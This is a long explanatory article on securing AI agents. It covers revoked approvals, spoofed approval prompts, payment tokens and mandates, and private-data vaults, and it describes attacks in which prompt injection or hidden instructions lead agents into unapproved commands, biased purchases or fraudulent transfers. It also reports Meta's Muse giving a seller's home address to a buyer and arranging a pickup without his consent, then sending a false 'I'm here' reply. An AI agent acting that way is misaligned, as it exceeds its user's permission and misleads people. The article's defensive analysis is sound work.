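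Santos-Grueiro also tested whether the models would notice a change by themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks in which the owner withdrew permission or changed a relevant fact partway through. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many times the agent finished the task without valid permission on a path with no final check. Each cell covers 36 runs, except for Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some of them.

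| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The three strongest models nearly always followed a notice that permission had been withdrawn, so they could apply the rule. But when they had to check for a withdrawal themselves, only GPT-5.6 Sol did so reliably. Even a model that always checked could miss a withdrawal made just after its last check, so the service has to check too. With the service's final check in place, none of the unauthorised actions went through. This follows from the design, because the check and the scoring applied the same rule.

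Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. A strict check also rejects harmless actions, which is a bigger drawback than the delay. In one set of tasks, a change to a field that the agent had never read cancelled the approval, because it covered the whole record. Of 16 simultaneous requests to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first had changed the version number.

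The remedy also works only if the service cooperates. The travel agency can add such a check to its own database, but not to the airline's servers. If separate systems hold the approvals and the records, the approval system can issue a single-use permission that expires quickly. The agent can still use this permission until it expires, even if someone withdraws the original approval.

He and Yu put a similar check in the broker, which creates a credential only after confirming that nobody has revoked the approval and that the target hasn't changed beyond a set tolerance. The broker refreshes its revocation data every five seconds and refuses all requests if it can't. It might therefore act on an approval revoked a few seconds earlier, but the design requires no change to the service's own software.

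### When what runs is not what the user saw

A user may also approve one thing while the agent does another. Many coding agents write the summary in their own approval prompts, so an attacker who controls the agent controls what the user reads. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, the agent describes a harmless action or pushes the dangerous part of a command out of view. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that reads "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the command downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it.

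Weng proposes having a separate trusted program write the approval prompt. The program decodes the actual command, shows the user what the command will do and labels anything it can't interpret "uninspectable". It ties the approval to a hash of that exact command. In three tests, the agent tried to swap in another command after the approval, and the program blocked all three attempts. Analysing a command took an average of 0.056 milliseconds.

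Weng then ran the program on two public collections of commands that he hadn't written. One contains 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary tools, and the program let 10.0% of them through without a prompt. All of these used tools on its trusted list. Many only wrote to temporary folders, but 21 were more serious, such as escaping from a text editor to run other commands. The other collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the program marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the trusted list.

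A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more attacks through. At 87%, the warnings would probably cause approval fatigue. The prototype also leaves out two parts the design relies on. Weng assumes that every command must pass through the trusted program, and that the agent can't draw over the prompt or answer it.

Even an exact match between the approved command and the executed one may not prevent unapproved changes. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) had Claude Code run an approved command that saves changes to a code project. The project contained a hook, a small script that runs automatically before each save, and this one added every changed file to the save. In 9 of 20 runs, the save included an edit that the approval hadn't covered, although nobody had attacked the agent and it had run exactly the approved command. Wang built the project to produce this problem, so the result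 doesn't indicate how often it happens in ordinary work.

Wang then designed a signed token that ties an approval to a particular user, agent, session, tool and command, with an expiry time. It stopped every case in which a different agent or a later session used someone else's approval. But it prevented only one of the nine failures with the hook, because every detail the token recorded was correct and the unwanted effect came from another program that the command had started.

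API requests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone at the travel agency approves the request "refund all cancelled bookings" when there are three, but there are ten by the time it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this change in a request's effect after approval stale consent. It proposes a program, EffectGuard, that does a trial run of risky actions so that the user can approve the result instead of the request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar system, EffectMatch, which turns the approved result into a permission that works once and lapses if the target, the values or the state of the data changes. With either approach, the staff member would approve three named refunds. If a fourth customer cancelled in the meantime, the staff member might have to approve the request again, even though the extra refund was proper.

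## How can an agent pay without holding the card number?

Anyone who has a card's number, expiry date and security code can try them at almost any online shop. An agent that types these details into the airline's payment form to buy a ticket is therefore handling information that could be used for many other purchases. A bank or card network can remedy this by issuing a substitute number that works only for that one purchase, an option that doesn't exist for passports and home addresses.

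### Tokens and single-use numbers

An agent can pay with a payment token, a substitute for a card number that works only under set limits, such as one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. A card network or payment processor usually issues the token and keeps the real number in a vault. When the merchant charges the token, the token's issuer looks up the real number and passes the payment to the user's bank, so neither the agent nor the merchant needs the real number.

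A single-use card number looks like an ordinary card number, so the airline can accept it without changing its software. The user's bank, or a company that works with a bank, issues the number, and only the issuer can link it to the user's account. The agent may have to read the number to type it into the form. If a hostile page tricks the agent into revealing it, a thief could use it before the airline charges it.

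| What the thief has | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| The real card details | Try them at any online shop until the bank cancels the card |
| A single-use number with a €300 limit | Make one payment of up to €300 at any shop |
| A token for one airline, with a €300 limit and a one-hour life | Pay that airline up to €300 within the hour |
| A token for one specific order | Pay for the user's own ticket |

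PCI SSC, the council that writes the card industry's security standards, advises companies in its *AI Principles* not to trust AI systems with unprotected card data. It says an AI system may use payment tokens or single-use numbers instead, and that limiting their merchant, spending and lifetime reduces the risk further. It also suggests a shortened card number where the system doesn't need the full one. The principles are guidance, but a company that falls under the council's existing standards must still meet those standards when it uses AI.

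### One flight, with the user present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, specifies who must check what when an agent buys something. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable software to do the checking.

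AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, which one company can combine:

| Role | In the flight booking | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The user's agent | Finds the flight and prepares the order |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on the user's phone | Shows the order and obtains consent, without using a language model |
| Credential provider | The digital wallet that holds the card | Checks the permission and supplies a token |
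| Merchant | The airline | Signs the order and checks that the user approved it |
| Merchant payment processor | The airline's payment company | Checks that the token belongs to the order and charges it |

Suppose the agent has found a ticket for €240 while the user is still there to approve it. Applied to this booking, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* are as follows:

1. The airline sends the agent a signed order that states the flight and the price.
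2. The agent asks the wallet which cards are available and picks one. It needs only a label, such as the last four digits.
3. The agent drafts two documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying. The Payment Mandate states the amount, the payee and the card.
4. The trusted surface shows both to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The trusted surface then signs them.
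5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a token. The wallet may get this token from the card network.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with its current order.
7. The payment processor checks that the token matches the order, takes the payment and issues a signed receipt.

The Payment Mandate contains a transaction number, $t$, that ties it to the order:

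$$t = H(J)$$

$J$ is the airline's signed order and $H$ is a hash function, as in SUDP. If anyone changes the flight or the price, the mandate no longer matches the order. The wallet receives the hash rather than the order, so the user's destination doesn't have to be shared with it.

The signature is the weaker part of the design, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate then proves only that the company vouches for the user's approval. In a dispute about what the agent did, the bank would be relying on that company's word.

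AP2's specification also states that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure when the user approves the final order. The mandates matter more when the user is no longer there to approve it.

### Buying after the user has left

The user might instead ask the agent to buy the ticket when the fare falls below €300. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the user to confirm it with a fingerprint or similar check. The user approves "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a final order. These mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without that key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that allows the agent to finish the task.

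When the fare drops, the agent fills in the final order and signs "closed" mandates with its own key. The airline checks the order against the conditions in the open Checkout Mandate, and the wallet checks the payment against those in the open Payment Mandate. Either can refuse and bring the user back to approve the final order, as the airline might if the instructions don't identify a particular ticket.

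The €300 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment processor. The airline therefore doesn't need to learn how much the user is willing to pay, unless it also processes its own payments. A seller who knew the limit could raise the price to match.

### What a 300-euro cap prevents

AP2's security documentation says that enforcing the conditions keeps worst-case losses "strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly. If so, limits set in advance might replace approval at checkout. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) notes that Meta reported purchases through its Muse agent averaging over $200, so €300 is a realistic cap to test this with.

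Suppose the user caps each payment at €300 and allows only one airline. The ticket the user wants costs €240, and an attacker has taken control of the agent.

| What the agent tries | Result | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €250 to a fake travel site | Blocked, because the payee is wrong | €0 |
| Buy a €640 business-class seat | Blocked, because it exceeds the cap | €0 |
| Buy the right flight at a €295 fare | Allowed | €55 |
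| Buy a non-refundable €280 ticket for the wrong day | Allowed | €280 |
| Buy a €300 airline gift voucher and send the code to the attacker | Allowed | €300 |
| Buy the right ticket, then another for €290 | Depends on who keeps count | €290 |

The cap greatly reduces how much a thief can take. If the card had €5,000 of available credit, stolen card details could cost the full €5,000 before the bank noticed, whereas a single capped payment could cost at most €300. But the cap doesn't prevent a bad purchase at the same price as a good one. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of an earlier version of AP2, reports that hidden instructions can bias an agent's choice of product, and such an attack can stay well within a spending limit.

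The user can limit what the agent buys by listing acceptable products and quantities in the Checkout Mandate. In AP2's example, the agent may buy one pair of shoes, in the red or blue style, and one pair of socks. Such a list would block the gift voucher. It would also block the ticket for the wrong day if the airline gave each flight on each date its own product code.

But a flight is harder to specify than a pair of shoes. The user would have to list every acceptable flight in advance, and a product code may not show whose name is on the ticket. Version 0.2 has no built-in condition for the passenger or the travel date, since its date condition covers the day of payment. Developers can define new conditions, but each one works only if the airline or wallet that has to check it supports it.

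Repeated purchases are another gap. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a receipt showing that one order has failed before it signs another under the same open mandate. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject an overlapping order, but AP2 doesn't require them to. It is odd to rely on the agent here when AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. It would be safer to have the wallet count the orders.

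Some tasks need repeated payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the user allow, for example, one payment a month for up to 12 months. With a cap of €300 per payment, a misled agent could then spend €3,600 in a year. The user can add a total budget, $B$, which the next payment, $a_n$, must satisfy:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} a_i + a_n \le B$$

With a budget of €1,000, three payments of €300 would pass and a fourth would fail, because it would bring the total to €1,200. A payment of €100 could still go through.

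AP2's documentation defines the per-payment limit as a whole number of cents, but a short example gives it as 100.50, and the budget example uses 1000.00. If one company's software wrote a €300 limit as 30000 cents and another's read that number as euros, the limit would become €30,000. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is now turning AP2 into a standard and could easily fix this.

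A strict cap also stops purchases that the user would have wanted. If the cap is €300 and a checked bag raises the price to €305, the agent has to reach the user or lose the fare. A €400 cap would avoid this, but would also let a misled agent spend €100 more.

Limits can therefore replace approval when the user would be happy with almost any purchase they allow, such as a fixed brand of printer ink from the usual shop. For a flight, they are a poor substitute for checking the date and the passenger's name before paying.

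### How the other programmes compare

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with a ChatGPT feature called Instant Checkout. The user saves a payment method in ChatGPT and chooses something to buy. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI then prepares a one-time payment request for the merchant's payment processor, with a maximum amount and an expiry time based on the user's choice. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the payment.

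ChatGPT's payment system and the processor handle payment details outside the model, so the model does not need to read the card number. The limits are based on a purchase the user has already selected, so they can be tighter than the conditions for a ticket the agent has not yet found. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* says OpenAI is not the "merchant of record", the business responsible for the sale. The merchant handles the payment as it would any other.

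Stripe provides the first compatible token, the Shared Payment Token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* labels the feature a private preview. Instant Checkout went live with Etsy, but Eco's *ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) Explained* refers to a "post-Instant-Checkout state", which suggests that OpenAI has since dropped or changed Instant Checkout.

Visa and Mastercard run the networks that carry many card payments, so their programmes can reach merchants and banks already on those networks. Mastercard lets only registered agents pay, using tokens from its network. Visa has a directory of verified agents and a protocol that helps merchants distinguish them from other automated traffic. Visa's agent payments also use tokens, which the network can turn back into real card numbers when it contacts the bank.

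| Programme | What the agent's software handles | When the real number comes in | Who bears a loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A card label, mandates and a token for one order | When the wallet or network processes the token | Existing payment rules, with mandates as evidence | Version 0.2, with sample programs |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token with an amount limit and an expiry time | When the processor creates the token and takes the payment | Existing card rules, with the merchant as seller | Launched in 2025; Stripe's token documentation says private preview |
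| Visa | A network token | When the network contacts the bank | Existing card rules | Live payments in Europe, announced in July 2026 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A network token | When the network contacts the bank | Existing card rules | Enabled for all its European card issuers |

Under existing card rules, a customer can dispute a payment through their bank, which may take the money back from the merchant. The merchant usually bears the loss from online fraud, but if the bank authenticated the customer, the bank usually bears it. These rules don't settle what happens when the real customer's own agent buys the wrong thing.

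The status column needs some caution too. Birch reports that more than 30 card issuers and merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com, took part in Visa's European launch. But he relies on the companies' own announcements, and a bank that can process agent payments may have few customers who make them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

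The schemes also don't yet fully work together. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to connect them, while PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Merchants worry about building for an agent that soon changes course, according to Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*. Stripe sells a service that spares merchants this work, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

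### Europe's rule on amount and payee

European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The customer has to prove their identity in at least two different ways, such as with a fingerprint and a registered phone. For online payments, Article 5 of Regulation 2018/389 adds "dynamic linking", which ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee. If the user approves €240 for the airline and the agent then tries to pay €260, the approval doesn't cover it.

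AP2's procedure with the user present fits this rule well, because the user sees the final amount and payee before approving them. AP2 still lets the bank run its own check through 3-D Secure, which banks use to ask online shoppers to confirm card payments. The user answers the bank's request on a trusted screen.

An open mandate fits less well, because the user approves a range of amounts before the final price is set. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) raised a similar objection to long-lived tokens in another kind of payment service, arguing that tokens tied to a customer instead of a specific payment order may undermine strong authentication. This argument is not an EBA ruling.

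Customers don't authenticate each merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), such as a monthly subscription charge. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under the draft EU Payment Services Regulation, companies can't avoid authentication by treating an agent's purchase as one of these transactions. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the draft on 29 October 2026, but the regulation is not yet law.

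On Berryman's reading, the deciding factor is who triggers the payment, and a customer who tells an agent to "buy me this" has triggered it. The draft also requires the customer to give the merchant a mandate under an agreement between them, but a customer who uses an agent usually gives the mandate to the agent. Labelling the payment differently in 3-D Secure doesn't help, because the label only records what the sender claims.

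A customer could still give the airline itself a standing mandate, which would require strong authentication at the start if they set it up remotely and a payment provider was involved. That might suit someone who always flies with one airline, but not an agent that compares ten. There are other exemptions, such as those for some small or low-risk payments. If none applied, the bank would have to ask the user to authenticate when the agent found the fare, even if the user had signed an open mandate the night before.

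### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. AP2's mandates and receipts could show that the customer had set a €300 limit and that the agent had kept to it. But an agent that bought the wrong €280 ticket would also have met every condition, and AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

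EMVCo, a technical standards body for card payments, is developing a shared record that companies involved in a payment could check to see what the customer had authorised. The record is still a proposal, and it would help more when an agent broke a clear instruction than when the instruction was vague.

Bank transfers raise a harder problem than cards. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a very small UK business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money. The business loses up to £1,000 on that invoice even though the limit works as intended.

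UK law offers two possible ways to recover the money. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but a customer can consent to payments in advance, so the bank could argue that the business had authorised the agent to pay. The business could reply that it had agreed to pay its suppliers, not a fraudster who had manipulated its agent. Separate rules in force since October 2024 require refunds when a fraudster tricks a customer into authorising a transfer. They cover very small businesses, but they define the fraud as deceiving "a consumer", and it's unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

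The business would have a stronger case if the agent were allowed to pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details, rather than any recipient it chose. This limit would also have blocked this fraud, because the new account wouldn't have been on the list of verified accounts.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In the meantime, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

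## How is personal data released when the agent has to reason about it?

A single-use number can replace a card number, but a courier needs the user's real home address and an airline needs their real passport number.

Personal data is also harder than a password to hide from the agent itself, because the agent may have to reason about it. For example, it may need the user's address to choose between two airports or compare delivery options. If a filter removes the address, the agent has to guess or ask the user. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a filter that breaks the task. A user asks for two cakes from Alice's Bakery, and software that removes every name from the request also removes the name of the shop.

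### Comparing an address without reading it

One solution is to have a trusted program do the part of the reasoning that needs the real value. In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Android that works this way. It replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the agent reads them. A placeholder for a password can be any label, but here the agent needs to know what kind of value it has so that it can plan around it. Each placeholder therefore combines a type, such as "home-address" or "payment-card", with a random identifier.

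The operating system keeps the real values in a vault and replaces them in app screens, files, notifications, replies from other programs and the agent's stored memory. App developers can mark which fields are sensitive. Where they haven't, AOHP applies detection rules that err on the side of hiding data.

To use a value, the agent sends the value's placeholder and a requested operation to a trusted program called the vault executor. The executor checks the release policy and, if necessary, asks the user. It can then compare, check, reformat or combine values. If the result is sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder. The executor can also put the real value straight into a form, or add it to a request as the request leaves the phone.

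Suppose the user in the flight example could leave from either of two airports. The fare is €240 from the first and €250 from the second, and the user is happy to pay €10 more to leave from the nearer one. In a system like AOHP, the choice could work as follows:

1. The agent finds both fares. It has the home-address placeholder but not the address.
2. It asks the executor which airport is closer to that placeholder.
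3. The executor checks where the value came from, the purpose, the destination, the sensitivity of the action and whether the user has approved it.
4. It compares the distances and answers that the second airport is closer.
5. The agent chooses the €250 flight.
6. When the agent reaches the billing form, the executor asks the user for approval and fills in the real address.

The answer in step 4 reveals a little about where the user lives. One answer is probably harmless, but a hijacked agent that could ask about hundreds of places might work out the address by elimination. The executor could return a placeholder instead, but then the agent couldn't tell which flight to choose. Somebody therefore has to decide how much the answers may reveal and how many the agent may get.

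The comparison also needs a map. If the executor used an online map service, it would release the address again, this time to the company that runs the service. Zhao and colleagues allow an agent to use a delivery address to estimate shipping costs only inside the protected environment, so the delivery rates presumably have to be available there too.

AOHP attaches a label to each sensitive value and keeps it attached when a program copies or transforms the value, a technique called taint tracking. The system checks the labels before data appears on a screen, goes into a file or leaves the phone. This should catch an address even if an agent has split it up or placed it inside a longer message.

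Zhao and colleagues compared AOHP with ordinary Android by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on 30 phone tasks. The average completion rate, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on ordinary Android. The 11 tasks that the agent finished on both took a total of 18.93 minutes on AOHP and 33.94 on ordinary Android. But AOHP also lets agents run apps in the background and read screens as structured text, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the time savings to such features, so the comparison doesn't show how the placeholders affect completion or speed.

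For the security test, the researchers built a payment app and marked its sensitive fields themselves. AOHP passed all five checks. For example, the agent saw account and card details only as placeholders, and a payment required the user's consent. An ordinary app would be a harder test, because AOHP might have to guess which fields to hide.

### Giving the search a less exact value

Seeam and colleagues consider agents that use two models. A small model on the user's device runs the task, and a larger model in the cloud helps with work that the small one does badly, such as finding a suitable dentist. They trust the device with everything but treat the cloud provider as an outsider. An agent trying to finish its task may send the provider far more data than a search needs, including details left over from earlier tasks. For example, it might include a user's availability for a client meeting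 in a request for a dinner reservation.

The program PrivScope edits each message before it leaves the device. It first picks out the individual details and records whether each came from the current request, stored data or an unknown source. It puts phone numbers, account identifiers, payment details and login details in a table that stays on the device. The agent needs these details to complete a booking, but not to search for one.

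The small model then judges which of the remaining details the search needs. A detail from an earlier task can go to the cloud only if the current request depends on it, as when a user asks to avoid the clinic they went to last time. PrivScope withholds details whose origin it can't trace and details the small model isn't confident about.

Before sending the rest, PrivScope makes them less exact. It has a fixed scale for common types of detail:

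| Type | Vaguest | | | Most exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Region | City | Neighbourhood | Exact address |
| Date | Month | Week | Range of days | Exact date |
| Time | Part of the day | Block of hours | Time window | Exact time |

For other types, such as symptoms, the small model creates a scale from specific to vague when it needs one. "Tooth pain" could become "dental concern" or just "health concern". Some details have no useful vaguer form, so the name of a shop or insurance company may go to the cloud unchanged.

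Ideally, PrivScope would send the vaguest message that still produces a usable answer:

$$\mathbf{k}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{k}} \sum_i k_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{Succ}(\hat{P}(\mathbf{k})) = 1$$

Here $k_i$ is the level of exactness chosen for detail $i$, with 0 as the vaguest, and $\hat{P}(\mathbf{k})$ is the message written at those levels. $\mathrm{Succ}$ equals 1 if the device can turn the cloud model's answer into a next step. PrivScope can't work this out during a task, because it would have to send several versions to the cloud to see which worked. Seeam and colleagues ran trials beforehand, starting with vague versions and recording the least exact level that worked for each type of task and detail.

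In the flight example, the cloud model might receive a city and a week and return a list of flights. The device could then use the user's exact address to find the nearest airport and their calendar to rule out flights at bad times. But fares vary by day, so a flight search may need more exact dates than a search for a dentist.

Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 medical-booking searches with three cloud models. Leakage from the user's profile fell from 17.7% without protection to 0.0% with PrivScope, and an attacker's re-identification rate fell from 64.3% to 23.1%. The remaining re-identification is probably hard to prevent, because a city, an insurer and a type of treatment can together identify one person even if none does alone.

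PrivScope also kept more of the suitable providers in the search results than the methods it was compared with. Task success stayed close to the unprotected level on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the abstract doesn't report the same for the third model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The editing added a few seconds on a laptop, thousands of times longer than a typical broker check, because a language model has to judge the details. That delay may matter little in a search that takes a minute.

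PrivScope protects against a provider that does its job but may study what it receives. It doesn't address prompt injection, and it doesn't control what the agent later enters into a clinic's or airline's booking form. The earlier AirGapAgent (2024) restricts an agent to the data that its task requires. Seeam and colleagues list it among work on agent privacy that doesn't cover the split between a device and the cloud.

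### When removing part of a string fails

PrivScope replaces an address with the name of a city. Rules that instead delete the identifying part of a value and keep the rest can easily miss identifying details. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) reports such a failure in a system that approves agents' actions for companies and keeps a permanent record of those actions.

A system that approves actions needs some information about them. To decide whether an agent may send an email outside the company, for example, it has to know where the email is going. But if the whole email goes into the record, it stays there for years, because the record is designed so that nobody can change it. Oswal therefore sorts the fields of each action into three groups. For an email, they work like this:

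| Field | What the approval system receives |
|---|---|
| Number of attachments | The number |
| Recipient's address | Only the part after the @ |
| Subject and body | Nothing |

The middle row is the difficult one, because a rule has to separate the useful part of a value from the identifying part. For a stored file, the approval system may need the file's folder but not whose file it is. Oswal's first rule for file locations failed to remove the identifier "patient-record-778812".

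Oswal's rule for web addresses treats a segment as an identifier if it is a number or a long random code, and keeps ordinary words such as "patients" because they describe the type of page. A rule that looks for purely numeric segments would miss "patient-record-778812" because it mixes words with a number, which may explain the failure. The corrected rule for file locations replaces segments that look like identifiers and always deletes the last segment.

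Street addresses are at least as irregular. Deleting the house number does little to hide where someone lives if their lane has only three houses, and some houses have a name instead of a number. A rule that deletes known identifiers leaks data whenever an identifier is in a format the rule's author didn't expect. Oswal's system instead works on whole fields and withholds any that nobody has classified, but the approval system may then refuse a legitimate action because it lacks the information to allow it.

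One of Oswal's tests searches the entire output for the identifying values, not just the fields that originally held them. This catches a rule that returns its input unchanged or moves a value to a different field.

The company may later need to prove what the agent did, so the agent's software computes a hash of the full details before it removes anything, and the record includes that hash. An auditor who obtains the original details from the company can check them against the hash. Oswal can also change the rules on what to withhold without invalidating older records. But the approval system never receives the full details, so it can't verify that the agent's software computed the hash from the real ones.

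### Following a value through the agent's program

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system that keeps values exact and controls where they can be sent. The model writes a short program for the task and GAAP runs it, so the model doesn't call outside services directly. The program refers to each stored value by its name, such as "date of birth", and GAAP looks up the real value only when the program runs.

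GAAP doesn't protect anything that the user types directly into a request. For example, someone who asks whether they can vote "as a 20-year-old" has told the model their age. Stanley and colleagues want users to write "given my age" instead, so that the program has to look up the date of birth.

Their main example is checking in for a flight. The program looks up details such as the date of birth and the airline rewards number and passes them to the airline's check-in service. GAAP labels each value and carries the labels over to anything the program derives from it, as AOHP does. Before every call to an outside service, GAAP compares the labels with a database of permissions. Each permission covers one value and one recipient. For the flight booking, the database might lead to these results:

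| Value | Recipient | Stored permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number | The airline | Allow | GAAP makes the call |
| Home address | A fare-comparison site | Deny | GAAP blocks the call |
| Passport number | A friend's email address | None | GAAP pauses and asks the user |

GAAP's database starts empty, so a user's first few tasks can involve many questions. GAAP saves each answer unless the user allows the release "just once", so a second check-in with the same airline needs no new questions if it uses the same details. Stanley and colleagues expect the burden to fall as people repeat tasks, but someone who often deals with new shops or new people would benefit less.

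The situation in the third row of the table could arise without anyone mentioning the passport. For example, the user might ask the agent to email a friend the check-in confirmation, on which the airline may have printed the passport number. GAAP logs everything it has sent to each service and treats whatever the service returns as possibly containing those values. The user then learns that the confirmation might disclose the passport number, which they could easily overlook if the question mentioned only a confirmation.

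GAAP relies on descriptions of each service to keep such warnings accurate. A description might state that a flight-status service can return the passenger's name but never the password. It also identifies everyone who receives the data. An email, for example, goes to both the email company and the recipient. Without a description, GAAP treats the service as if it could return everything it has ever received. This is safe, but it probably leads to more questions about releases that wouldn't happen.

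A program might search for flights from one airport if the user lives in the north of the city and from another if not. The search wouldn't contain the address, but the choice of airport would reveal whether the user lives in the north. GAAP prevents this leak by applying the address label to every step that depends on the choice. The fare site would therefore need permission to receive the address, even though it would receive only an airport code. If the user refused, the search might not run.

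Some judgements, such as whether a hotel is convenient for someone's home address, may be too imprecise for a fixed comparison, so the model itself has to read the address. GAAP treats the model's provider as another outside recipient and requires the user's permission to send the address to the provider. If the model then writes a new program based on the address, every call in that program carries the address label.

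In tests on tasks and attacks from earlier research and from practice, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data, including some that succeeded against other protective systems. It reduced the task success rate by up to 10%. The protection holds even if an attacker controls the model, because the model can't make a call that GAAP refuses. But it depends on correct descriptions of the services and sensible answers from the user.

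GAAP protects only the secrecy of data, so a misled agent could still book the wrong flight. Its permissions also aren't tied to a purpose, so once the airline is allowed to receive the home address for billing, GAAP would also let the agent send it to the airline for a marketing survey. AOHP's policy takes the purpose into account, which raises the question of who decides what the purpose is.

### A keyboard for 15 dollars

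In some tasks, another person needs the exact address, so neither a placeholder nor a neighbourhood is enough. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's newly launched agent, Muse, handle the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge.

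In *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) reconstructs the evening from a message Muse later sent to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned about it late that night and told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

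David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, offered to investigate. He said that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out that Singleton's statement didn't explain this case, and that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Sataua reported three weeks later that Meta had contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong.

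Meta's agent Muse needs approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail or completing a purchase, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit its permissions by task, service, transaction or time. A message that contains a home address seems at least as sensitive as an ordinary email. But an agent that asked before every message to a buyer would save a seller hardly any work, so the approval rule has to distinguish messages that give the seller's address from those that only confirm an item is still available.

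### Storing an address and releasing it

Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, calls the released value the seller's "pickup address". If Robb had entered his home as the pickup location, he must have expected some buyer to receive it eventually. A buyer coming to collect a keyboard is a proper recipient of the address, so this case is less clear than one in which an agent sends a passport number to a stranger.

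Robb says, though, that he hadn't accepted the buyer, the price or a pickup that evening. Muse appears to have treated an address stored for pickups as one it could give out whenever it arranged a pickup. That would have been reasonable if Robb had told Muse to arrange pickups by itself. But if he had only asked it to answer buyers and negotiate, Muse took permission to store the address as permission to release it, which nobody had given.

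This mistake is easy to build into an agent with a memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once", such as by remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. That is useful, but someone who mentions a detail once usually hasn't said who else may have it.

GAAP stores the user's decision to let a value into the database separately from any permission for an outside party to receive it. A new buyer would be a new recipient, so GAAP would ask before sending the address. But if whoever described the Marketplace service had named only Facebook as the recipient of a message, and not the buyer who would read it, Robb's permission for Facebook to have his address would have covered every buyer on the site.

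### What one question would have cost

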